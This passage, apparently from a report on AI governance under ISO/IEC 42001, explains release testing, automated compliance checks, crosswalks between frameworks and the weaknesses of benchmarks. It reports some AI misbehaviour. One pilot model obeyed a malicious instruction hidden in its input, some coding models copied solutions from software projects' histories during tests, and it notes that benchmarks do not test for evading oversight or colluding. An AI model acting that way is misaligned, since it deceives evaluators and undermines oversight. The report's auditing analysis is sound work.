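A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% meets the company's criterion but would usually fail either test. To pass reliably, it would need a larger sample or a lower failure rate. A failed test therefore means that the company has not shown that the rate is below 1%, but it does not prove that the rate is above 1%. Under the company's own rule, failing the test is enough reason to hold back a release.

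The company has to choose one plan before it sees any results. Suppose it runs 299 conversations, finds one failure, and only then decides to continue to 473 under the more lenient rule. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%. If the company instead repeated the 299-conversation test on the same version until it passed, with up to three attempts, the chance of passing would be about 14%. A dated plan and a record of every attempt let an auditor detect both practices.

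The calculation also depends on how the company chooses the conversations. Nessler and colleagues say the company should describe the intended use precisely enough that an outsider could draw random cases from it. The company should draw the sample after training the model, and the developers must not have any information about the test cases beforehand. The conversations must be independent, so 299 rewordings of ten questions would not count as 299 trials. Even a large sample could give a misleading result if it were unrepresentative.

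An overall rate can also hide a serious problem in a small group. If 5% of relevant conversations concern pension transfers, a sample of 299 will include about 15 of them. Even if none of those 15 contains a failure, the failure rate for that subject could still be as high as 18%. The company can test more conversations from critical areas and adjust the calculation to account for the extra sampling. Nessler and colleagues accept this approach if a precise mathematical argument supports it.

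Finally, the reviewers must recognise prohibited advice. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) reports that small changes in the style of answers raised an AI judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. If the invented company's judge missed 24% of prohibited advice, 299 conversations with no detected failures would support only a limit of about 1.3%. The company would need 393 to support its limit of 1%. It could estimate the judge's error rate by having people review a sample that includes known failures.

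### Checks that run at every release

Teams will not run a test at every release if it takes weeks to arrange. Several proposals therefore build the steps linking test results to requirements into the software that developers use to train and release AI systems.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a NIST format that cloud providers use to document security controls for the US government. A compliance officer writes each check in a file that developers store alongside the model's code. The file names the metric and the threshold, and links the check to the AI policy (clause 5.2), the objective (6.2), the risk (6.1.2) and its treatment (6.1.3). It also has fields for the reasons behind the threshold and for any consultation with affected people. If a check fails, an auditor can trace the result back to the policy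 that the check supports.

During training, the software records digital fingerprints of the data and the finished model, the versions of the programs in use, and the result of each check. If a check fails, the company can choose to record the failure, send a warning, or halt the process. Each failure also adds an open item to a repair plan.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried this with five checks on a public dataset of 1,000 credit applicants. Four passed. The fifth, which compared the rates of favourable outcomes for different age groups, found a ratio of 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, so the software opened a repair item. The developers then reweighted the data to reduce the difference between women and men. This did not reduce the difference between age groups, so the item stayed open. The strictest setting would have stopped training.

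The case also shows that a person still has to check the limits, the figures and the clause references. The limit for the gender ratio was 0.80, following a US guideline on fair employment, while the limit for age was much looser. An auditor should look for the reason in the field provided for it. The gender check passed with a ratio of 0.818, but Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also report rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. These give a ratio of 0.787, which would fail, so an auditor would have to ask which data each figure describes. The paper also assigns corrective action to clause 10.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers continual improvement, instead of clause 10.2, and software would copy an error like this into every record it produced.

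Paul and Nandy report that their full set of pre-release checks added about 45 minutes to the advisory chatbot's release process. A manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours and found eight problems, and the automated approach found the same eight in 18 hours. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures, so automation mainly saved time on collecting evidence rather than interpreting it. Paul and Nandy's system also reacts to changes between releases. Minor signals trigger new robustness tests within four hours, more serious ones add a manual risk review within 48 hours, and the discovery of a new ability triggers a full reassessment.

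*Who judges the judges?* (2026) goes further and treats compliance as something to measure continuously while the system is in use. A panel of AI models evaluates the system against criteria that each have a weight and a minimum threshold. The minimums matter because a weighted average can hide a serious failure. In the pilot by Quintino and colleagues, one model scored 7.13 on a scale of 1 to 10 but was excluded because it obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in its input, which broke a mandatory criterion. The other model had an unresolved problem with a different mandatory criterion, which concerned where it processed personal data. Applying the rule strictly would have excluded both models, so someone had to decide whether extra controls could make up for the second model's problem. The pilot covered only two models and 20 scenarios, but someone would still have to make such decisions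 in a larger one.

Automation can strengthen the links from the test to the record, and it can enforce a decision that people made earlier. With automation, auditors also need to find out who can change a check from "halt" to "record only". If any engineer can do so the night before a release, the threshold gives the company little control. An auditor may learn more about governance from the log of such changes than from the scores. Paul and Nandy warn that a passing result covers only the criteria that someone wrote into the system.

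### Where red teaming fits

Srivastava and colleagues propose fitting red teaming into ISO/IEC 42001. Its scope, procedures, tools and safety limits would come under operation (clause 8). Its metrics, internal audits and management review would come under performance evaluation (clause 9), and the response to its findings would come under improvement (clause 10). They argue that this would turn attacks on a system into evidence suitable for certification, and would keep red teaming going when particular staff leave.

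The proposal is useful because red teams often report to engineers, who may fix a fault without telling the people who manage risk. The proposal should also include clause 6, on planning. The risk assessment should determine what the red team attacks, and an unexpected successful attack should lead to a new entry in the risk register.

A red-team result needs its own acceptance criterion. Paul and Nandy tried 200 attacks on the advisory chatbot, and 8% produced prohibited advice. The same result for the invented company's chatbot would not contradict a rate below 1% in ordinary conversations, because the attacks were not a random sample of what customers write. The company could set a separate limit for a fixed set of attacks, or require staff to investigate every successful attack. Srivastava and colleagues add that a company should repeat the exercise, because attack success rates vary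 between sessions, and should test a banking chatbot with attacks that concern banking.

### What a clean result shows, clause by clause

Suppose the invented company releases version 4.2 of its chatbot after it completes 299 representative conversations without a failure. This result is much stronger evidence for some requirements than for others.

| Clause or control | What the result shows | What it does not show |
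|---|---|---|
| Roles and authorities (5.3) | Almost nothing | Whether anyone could have stopped the release |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2, 8.2) | The rate of one known failure in version 4.2 is probably below 1% | Whether the company missed other risks or judged the harm correctly |
| AI objectives (6.2) | The company can measure this objective and has met it for now | Whether 1% is a suitable objective |
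| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | The company carried out a defined test, if the plan has an earlier date | Whether the test covers the other ways the chatbot could fail |
| Deployment (A.6.2.5) | The version met this release requirement, if the version numbers match | Whether the other release requirements were appropriate |
| Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | A baseline for later comparison | How the chatbot behaves after release |
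| Performance evaluation (9.1) | The company made a measurement and kept the result | Whether anyone evaluated the management system itself |
| Corrective action (10.2) | Nothing, because there was no failure to correct | Whether the company would find and remove a cause |

The gaps at the top and bottom of the table are the hardest to fill. As long as every test passes, nobody has to use the authority to stop a release, and nobody has to investigate a failure, so an auditor can read the procedures for both but cannot yet see whether they work.

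### When the test fails

Suppose that on 12 May version 4.2 fails 7 of its 299 conversations. The marketing department has already announced the new version, but the next day the release manager postpones the release. The engineers find that in all seven conversations the chatbot copied its recommendation from a licensed adviser's old letters, which a colleague had added to its document collection, and they remove the letters.

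Removing the letters corrects the fault, but it happened because anyone could add documents without a review, so the company introduces one. Staff also check a second chatbot that uses the same collection and find that it has been quoting the letters too. On 27 May the repaired version passes a test with 299 new conversations, and the manager approves the release. In August, staff confirm that every new document has been reviewed and that a sample of live conversations contains no similar advice.

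This record provides some of the evidence that a clean pass lacks. Someone had the authority to stop a release and used it despite the downsides (5.3, A.6.2.5). Staff looked for the cause, searched for similar faults elsewhere, and later checked that the repair had worked (10.2). The company also learned about a risk that it may have to add to its risk assessment (8.2). The fresh conversations matter because engineers could have made the chatbot pass the original 299 without changing its behaviour in others.

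Why might this be better evidence of good governance than a pass? A pass is likely at a well-run company, but it is also fairly likely at a badly run one with a good supplier. A badly run company is much less likely to stop a release and remove the cause. Some invented numbers make the comparison clearer. Suppose that well-governed companies fail 20% of such tests and badly governed ones 40%. After a failure, the well-governed stop the release 95% of the time and the badly governed 30%. Having stopped it, they remove the cause 80% and 20% of the time. If an auditor starts out thinking that either kind of company is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives these results:

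| What the record contains | Share of well-governed companies | Share of badly governed companies | Chance that the company is well governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Test failed, release stopped, cause removed | 15.2% | 2.4% | 86% |
| Test failed, release stopped, cause not removed | 3.8% | 9.6% | 28% |
| Test failed, release went ahead | 1% | 28% | 3% |

On these assumptions, a pass barely changes the auditor's opinion. Stopping the release after a failure is not enough either, because badly governed companies have more failures to respond to. Removing the cause of the failure as well is stronger evidence of good governance. The strongest evidence is against a company that records a failure and releases the system anyway, because such a company is almost certainly badly governed. Other assumptions would change the percentages. For example, if badly governed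 companies removed causes as often as well-governed ones, the 86% would fall to about 61%, barely more than after a pass.

This comparison is about governance, not safety, so a customer choosing between two chatbots would still have reason to prefer the one that passed at the first attempt. A company might also have few failed release tests because its engineers find faults earlier, so an auditor should not treat a clean history alone as suspicious. The auditor could instead ask for examples of faults that staff found during development, or of a time when someone delayed the release of any AI system.

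If auditors openly rewarded repaired failures, companies would have a reason to stage them. A team could leave in an obvious fault, catch it in the test and file an impressive repair report. Staging is harder when different people and systems record events as they happen, for example in a dated plan, an automated log, a message postponing the launch and a complaint from marketing. A real failure also tends to leave other awkward evidence, such as a missed deadline or a second product with the same fault.

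## What do published mappings between tests and governance requirements show?

The company with the savings chatbot worked out for itself which requirement its test supported. Several organisations have published general mappings that could save others some of this work. Some are crosswalks, tables that pair items in one framework with the corresponding items in another. Others sort benchmarks under legal duties and count the duties that no benchmark addresses.

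### What the crosswalks pair

AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework from Singapore, with a software toolkit. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs it. The foundation's 2024 *Crosswalk* pairs the framework's items with the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001.

| Annex A controls | Matching AI Verify items |
|---|---|
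| Policies (A.2) | One organisational item |
| Internal organisation (A.3) | Accountability; one organisational item |
| Resources (A.4) | One organisational item |
| Impact assessment (A.5) | Safety; social and environmental well-being |
| Life cycle (A.6) | Explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight; organisational items |
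| Data (A.7) | Reproducibility, robustness, data governance |
| Information for interested parties (A.8) | Transparency |
| Use of AI systems (A.9) | One organisational item |
| Third parties and customers (A.10) | Accountability |

The life-cycle row mostly connects the standard to more questions about process, rather than to technical tests. Each item in the *AI Verify testing framework* consists of a desired outcome, a process for achieving it, and evidence that the company followed the process. The company states whether it has completed the process and points to its documents. The toolkit for traditional AI also runs technical tests, but only for explainability, robustness and fairness. The other eight of the framework's 11 principles, including security and safety, have only process checks. A robustness item in the crosswalk is therefore a question about how the company works, and a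 test result is one kind of evidence for the answer.

The crosswalk also pairs groups of controls with groups of items. Seven life-cycle controls, from system requirements to event logs, share one cell, so a reader cannot tell which of them a particular fairness item supports. The crosswalk omits Clauses 4 to 10, which include the requirements for internal audit, management review and corrective action.

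IMDA has since extended AI Verify to generative AI. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a software tool for this version helps companies document their process checks and produces a summary report, while technical testing is separate and complements the framework. In May, NIST (2025) published a crosswalk between the updated framework and its own guidance on generative AI. More than 60 rows of the crosswalk map to accountability items and only nine to robustness items. Its item numbers go as high as Security 5.14 and Accountability 9.12, whereas the 2024 crosswalk stops at Security 5.7 and Accountability 9.8. It cites no organisational items, although the 2024 crosswalk's only match for an AI policy was an organisational item. A company that uses the older crosswalk with the current framework should check every item number.

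### Why a matching row proves little

NIST has also mapped ISO/IEC 42001 to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that lists desirable outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. This mapping covers the standard's clauses as well as its controls, though it uses the final draft of the standard.

Thirteen of the outcomes under "measure" concern how an organisation evaluates its AI systems. The crosswalk maps only five of them to the control on verification and validation, and those five do not include the outcomes on security, privacy and fairness. It maps security evaluation to controls on roles, policies, data, impact assessment and design documents, and fairness evaluation to controls on assessing effects on individuals, groups and society.

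AI Verify's crosswalk places fairness under the life cycle instead. Both choices are defensible, because a bias test helps to verify a system and its result can inform an impact assessment. But companies that follow different crosswalks will file the same test report under different controls.

Neither pairing shows that one item satisfies the other. If the ranking company measured a 14-point gap in recall without considering how a wrongful rejection affects an applicant, it would have a fairness evaluation but no impact assessment. It could also write a thoughtful impact assessment without running the software.

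The problem gets worse when someone combines crosswalks. NIST's crosswalk pairs the outcome of documenting test sets and tools with four controls, one of which concerns communicating incidents to users. A company that followed the rows mechanically could file a list of its test sets as evidence that it tells users about incidents. The crosswalk also contains errors, such as a row that gives the control on AI roles the title "Management review inputs", which belongs to clause 9.3.2.

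One remedy is to record how close each match is. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes how the auditing firm Eticas maps 70 AI risks to 18 frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, and labels each match as exact, close, broader, narrower or merely related. The risk of worse outcomes for protected groups has ten matches in eight frameworks, none of them exact. Its match with the ISO/IEC 42001 control on impact assessment is only close because, in the paper's words, "a harm and an activity are not the same kind of thing".

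That distinction applies to almost any mapping between tests and a management system standard. The labels serve as a warning against treating a row as proof, but they still depend on judgement because Eticas's own auditors assign them by hand.

### How much of the standard concerns governance

*CEDAR-42001*, the method for AI that controls physical equipment, gives a rough count of the requirements that concern a technical part of a system. It splits Clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions, one for each duty that an auditor can assess separately.

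In this method, an assessor first records how far the evidence meets each duty and how serious a failure would be. Software then applies 26 rules in order of priority to classify the result as conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor nonconformity, a major nonconformity or "not assessed".

The second stage adds the diagnosis. The assessor assigns the duty to governance or to one of seven layers of the system, such as sensing, communication, AI decision-making or human supervision. The assessor also scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

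- traceability, or whether records link the duty to decisions and people;
- operation, or whether staff follow the practice consistently;
- monitoring, or whether anyone checks that it works;
- improvement, or whether faults lead to changes;
- integration, or whether the practice is coordinated across layers.

The software turns the scores into a maturity level, compares it with a target that rises with the potential harm, and recommends an action.

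The study applies this to Meridian Robotics, a fictional operator of mobile robots with a full set of fictional records. Meridian is good at conventional safety, with an independent emergency stop and validated stopping distances. Its AI management is weaker. Nobody monitors how its models perform in service, and its management system excludes the network that carries stop commands to the robots.

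| Finding for Meridian | Questions |
|---|---|
| Conformity | 143 |
| Opportunity for improvement | 1 |
| Minor nonconformity | 8 |
| Major nonconformity | 7 |
| Total | 159 |

Of the 159 questions, 127 (80%) concerned governance and 32 concerned a layer of the robots. This supports the view that technical tests cannot directly assess most of the clauses. However, the 80% figure probably overstates the point for the standard as a whole, because the method adds no questions for the Annex A controls, which contain the most testable requirements, such as verification and data quality.

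The study also measures how strong the evidence of conformity was. A conforming practice falls in the high-assurance band if its scores for monitoring, improvement and integration average at least 2.5. Only 49 of the 143 conforming practices (34%) reached that band. Meridian documented its practices better than it checked whether they worked. Across all 159 questions, it averaged 2.78 for traceability, 1.86 for monitoring and 1.65 for integration.

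These figures don't show how common such weaknesses are in real companies. The company's records were invented for the study, and the scores and thresholds also come from it. Under four other definitions of the top band, it holds between 22% and 46% of the conforming practices, so the share depends heavily on the definition. One analyst wrote the 159 questions, and another might have split the clauses differently. The software always gives the same output for the same scores, but nobody has tested whether two assessors would give the same scores. Meridian's records triggered only nine of the 26 rules.

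The second case was a real incident in San Francisco in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre was complete.

Using public records, the study could assess 51 of the 159 questions. It found nonconformities for 50 and conformity for one. Investigators write about what failed and seldom describe routine work that went well, so these results don't measure how well Cruise was run. The accident also took place two months before ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, so Cruise could not have been following it.

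The 108 questions that the study could not assess are perhaps the more useful result. Regulators and a law firm had investigated the accident, yet their published findings did not contain enough information to assess two-thirds of the requirements. An outsider judging a company's AI governance will usually have much less information.

Two of the major nonconformities in this case were a failure to communicate fully about the accident and the unsafe choice to pull over. A plain list of findings would rate them as equally severe, but the extra diagnosis also assigns the first to governance and the second to AI decision-making, where engineers can test a repair. *CEDAR-42001* runs no such tests itself, so even its high-assurance band describes a company's records, not the safety of its robots.

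### Benchmarks mapped to legal duties

The most detailed attempts to link benchmarks to rules concern EU law, not ISO/IEC 42001. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the EU AI Act's duties into 18 technical requirements for large language models and looked for benchmarks to measure each one. They then ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, converted each result to a score between 0 and 1, and averaged the scores.

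Some duties are straightforward to translate into a test, though the test may match the duty only loosely. For example, the Act says that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system. The benchmark for this duty consists of 74 yes-or-no questions about whether the model is human, some of them misleading, and the score is how often the model answers no. However, a company could meet the duty with an on-screen notice, whatever the model answers. Customers who never ask would also not be informed, even if the model always answers correctly.

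Other duties had no usable benchmark:

- Human oversight imposed no technical requirement on the model itself, because it depends on the surrounding system and the people who use it.
- Corrigibility, here meaning how easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome, had no clear technical definition.
- Explainability had no rigorous measure, since the reasons a model gives for its answers are often unreliable.

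In some cases a benchmark existed but revealed little. Guldimann and colleagues checked for copyright problems by testing whether models had memorised certain well-known books, and checked privacy by testing whether models could supply particular people's personal details. They did not know what most of the models had been trained on, so they guessed which books and people to try. All 12 models scored at least 0.98 for copyright and a perfect 1 for privacy. All 12 scored 0 for traceability because none marked its text with a watermark that software could detect.

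Scores like these distort an average. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, which is the average of its scores for five principles. Without its 1.00 for privacy and data governance, where no model scored below 0.99, the average would be 0.80. Fairness separated the models more clearly, with scores from 0.37 to 0.63.

These numbers don't show whether a model complies with the Act. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, a summary of the study, describes the scores as relative measures and notes that the study proposes no compliance thresholds. The framework also has no official standing. Developers have since replaced the 12 models, but the framework is still in use. The project's software page, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), describes a version built on Inspect, a widely used program for running AI evaluations, with a public leaderboard and an invitation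 to contribute new mappings. LatticeFlow AI also reported a later run on smaller models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models did well on avoiding toxic text but poorly on cybersecurity and bias.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) started from benchmarks, whereas Guldimann and colleagues started from the law and searched for benchmarks. It checked which parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI were addressed by each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. The code lists 13 capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and nine propensities (tendencies in behaviour), such as inventing facts.

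There were too many questions to label by hand, so an AI model labelled them. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers compared three models' labels with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the code lists | Questions out of 194,955 |
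|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Planning over long periods | 851 |
| Helping with cyberattacks | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
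| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Even a large number of questions can overstate how well a category is tested. Most of the questions on inventing facts come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, where any wrong answer counts as an invention. TruthfulQA, which is designed to provoke false statements, supplies only 738. BBQ alone supplies 96% of the questions on bias, so a flaw in it would affect almost all the evidence on bias from these six benchmarks. The code's category for handling images, sound and video has 9,502 questions, but most only describe a picture in words.

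Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories into four major risks. They report that 88% of the questions are relevant to harmful manipulation and 0.4% to loss of control. The 88% is probably too high, because the calculation adds the categories together and so counts questions that fall into several of them more than once. It also counts every factual question as related to manipulation, which is a broad interpretation.

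The zeros partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues chose five that major developers commonly report, plus a newer one called Humanity's Last Exam. They left out programming benchmarks. They also left out SecureBio, a set of tests on biological risks, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. Developers have also commissioned specialised and often confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The study therefore shows that a company could report strong results on six well-known benchmarks without having tested whether its AI can evade oversight, but it does not show that nobody tests for this.

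### What testing real systems added

Few published mappings include tests of a real system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* used the Fraunhofer catalogue to assess a system that recognises emotions in faces, taken from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. The researchers rebuilt the original model, assessed it under two of the catalogue's six headings, reliability and fairness, then improved it and assessed it again.

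| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with four emotions | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (0 is certain, 1.39 is a pure guess) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The original system's documents reported an accuracy that looked tolerable. An auditor who read only that figure would have missed what new tests later showed, which is that the model was barely more confident in its answers than someone choosing among four emotions at random. The fairness criteria also required new work, because the original training data contained no information on age, race or gender. The researchers had to add it before they could compare groups.

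The improved model passed, but that result depended heavily on who set the criteria. The researchers accepted an accuracy of only 45.61% for people over 70 because older people were not the installation's main audience, and said this would have to be fixed before the model was put to other uses. They counted the rise in confidence as an improvement, yet the new model's average confidence is about 10 points above its accuracy. If both figures describe the same images, the model is now overconfident, and a calibration check would have shown this. The old and new models' accuracy figures are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed the test data as well as the model.

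The researchers were assessing their own system, and they say clearly that passing did not make it compliant with the EU AI Act. The trial is still encouraging evidence about mappings, because specific criteria led people to run tests they had not run before, and those tests found real faults.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues use leaks of personal data to show the steps from a named risk to a grade. The test places email addresses in a model's context, the text available to it, and then uses prompts meant to make the model reveal them. The results come from a public benchmark run on an early version of GPT-4.

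| Examples of leaking shown to the model first | Addresses revealed | Severity (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The average, 45%, hides the most useful finding, which is that the model's protection fails after a single example. Eticas therefore bases the grade on the worst result, which gives this model an E, the lowest grade. It also records whether the problem appeared in one test or several. The thresholds depend on how the leak happens. A model that repeats personal data from its training reaches severity 5 at a rate of 30%, but the threshold is 60% for data from its context, because a user put that data there and may know about the exposure.

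The method is clear, and readers can challenge the thresholds because Eticas published them. For most other risks, the company keeps its tests and thresholds private. It has tried the whole process on only two subjects, privacy and bias. The category closest to a management system covers an organisation's skills, leadership and capacity to use AI. It is one of two categories that Eticas still classes as "emerging".

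Singapore instead let the choice of tests depend on the application. *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which organisations that already used generative AI worked with specialist testing firms. More than 100 people from over 30 organisations took part, and the tests ran from March to May 2025. According to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, an article from Singapore's Economic Development Board, the organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. They used the lessons in a voluntary starter kit for other businesses.

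The pilot did not map its tests to ISO/IEC 42001, but its conclusion applies to any such mapping. A mapping table can suggest that a chatbot needs a test for invented facts, but someone who knows the business still has to decide which facts matter and what counts as a wrong answer.

### Where coverage is good, thin or missing

The studies used different methods but agree reasonably well on where tests exist. The table lists their results alongside the parts of ISO/IEC 42001 that each kind of test could support.

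| Coverage | Subject | Related requirements | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Factual errors, toxic text, changes in wording, stereotypes | Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Many public benchmarks, though stereotypes depend heavily on one |
| Thin | Unfair decisions, personal data, copyright, help with cyberattacks or weapons | Risk assessment (6.1.2); impact assessment (A.5.4) | Few questions, or tests that almost every model passes |
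| Missing from the benchmarks studied | Explanations, ease of correction, evading oversight, interaction between AI systems | Risk assessment (6.1.2); monitoring (A.6.2.6) | No agreed measure, or only specialised tests |
| Outside the reach of model tests | Leadership, authority, internal audit, management review | Clauses 5.1, 5.3, 9.2 and 9.3 | The requirements concern people and decisions |

The reasons call for different responses, because more research could produce a better test of explanations but not a test of a manager's authority.

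The table omits data quality (A.7.4) because Guldimann and colleagues could not obtain the training data behind the models they tested. They had planned to check it for toxic text and for hostile language about particular groups. The ranking company can access its own application records, so data quality may be one of the easiest requirements to test inside a company, even though it looks untestable in a study of public models.

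## When is a benchmark score weak evidence?

A high benchmark score can be weak evidence for several reasons, even when the benchmark matches the requirement. An auditor who knows these reasons can ask better questions about a test report.

### The score measures something else

A benchmark has construct validity if its score reflects the property that people use it to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the property they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were open to dispute, a common problem for benchmarks of qualities such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks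 that companies released without peer review. Pairs of reviewers also agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

A score on the bias benchmark BBQ can mislead because it may reflect how well a model reasons rather than how biased it is. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks that measure the same property should produce similar rankings, but BBQ's accuracy rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

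Safety benchmarks with the same label have often ranked models quite differently. The benchmarks could all be well made, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently. The statement "we tested for bias" is therefore too vague to support a claim of conformity.

A benchmark's questions may also be faulty. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults, such as wrong reference answers or missing information, in 25.7% of all tasks and 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks. The agent also makes mistakes, and on three benchmarks with lists of known faults, only 41% to 58% of its findings closely matched a listed fault, although at least one list was incomplete.

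Human reviewers have found similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made only months earlier.

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark developers to define precisely what they want to measure, explain why the tasks represent it and analyse models' errors. An auditor can do a quicker check by asking the company to explain how the benchmark relates to the requirement, then reading 20 of the benchmark's questions.

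### The average hides the errors that matter

A valid measure can still be wrong for a particular use. In its report on benchmarking, ISO/IEC give the example of software that detects objects for a driverless car. Developers often report mean average precision, which scores detection separately for each class of object and then averages the classes. Suppose two systems get these scores:

| Class of object | System A | System B |
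|---|---|---|
| Street signs | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Traffic lights | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Cars | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Lorries | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Pedestrians | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.85 |

System A has the better average but is much worse at detecting pedestrians. Such a weakness can be even harder to see in a simple count of detected objects. If a road scene dataset contains 10,000 objects, of which 200 are pedestrians, a system that finds 70% of the pedestrians and 99% of the other objects will find 98.4% of all objects while missing 60 pedestrians.

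A benchmark score is also weaker evidence when it doesn't reflect how people use the output. ISO/IEC note that evaluating a medical classifier by its F1 score assumes that clinicians have time to act on all its predictions, when they can usually act on only a few. The ranking company has the same problem if recruiters read only the top 20 of 10,000 applications, because the share of suitable people among those 20 is then more informative than the F1 score for all applicants.

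The remedy is to set a separate limit for each group or type of error that could cause serious harm, though testing these limits can be expensive when the dangerous cases are rare.

### The model has seen the questions

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data, so that the score partly reflects memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways this can happen: developers may collect the benchmark's own files from the web, collect blog posts or teaching material that discuss the questions, train the model further on similar questions, or deliberately add test questions to raise the score. Because contamination can be accidental, it does not prove that a developer cheated.

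OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) contains some of the clearest recent evidence that models have been trained on benchmark tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source software, and the original repairs are public. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model needed only the task's identifier. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

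A company cannot easily prove that its model was not trained on the test questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect this. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear in training data, so much of the remaining evidence of ability comes from hard questions that few people have copied. An auditor could ask for separate results on the newest and hardest questions.

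Switching to a newer benchmark may help only briefly. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because their tests were too weak to catch an incomplete repair. Models can also find answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the software projects' histories.

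### The company reports its best result

Every measured score includes some luck, and choosing the best of several scores also selects for luck. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points above the variants' true score. With 27 variants, it will be about 20 points above.

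Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the organisers of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, let some companies test many model variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The gap was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies, so luck alone can move a model several places. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on the same ranking. They disclose this, and the experiment does not depend on their opinion of the ranking.

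A company can also choose a different system for each test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. In another case, OpenAI secretly funded the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and then advertised its o3 model's result on it. OpenAI's promise not to train on the benchmark was only verbal.

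It is less clear how much such practices distort benchmark scores in general. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' results on nine benchmarks that leading developers report and ten that they do not. It found no statistically significant sign that developers were tuning models to the first group or reporting scores strategically. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

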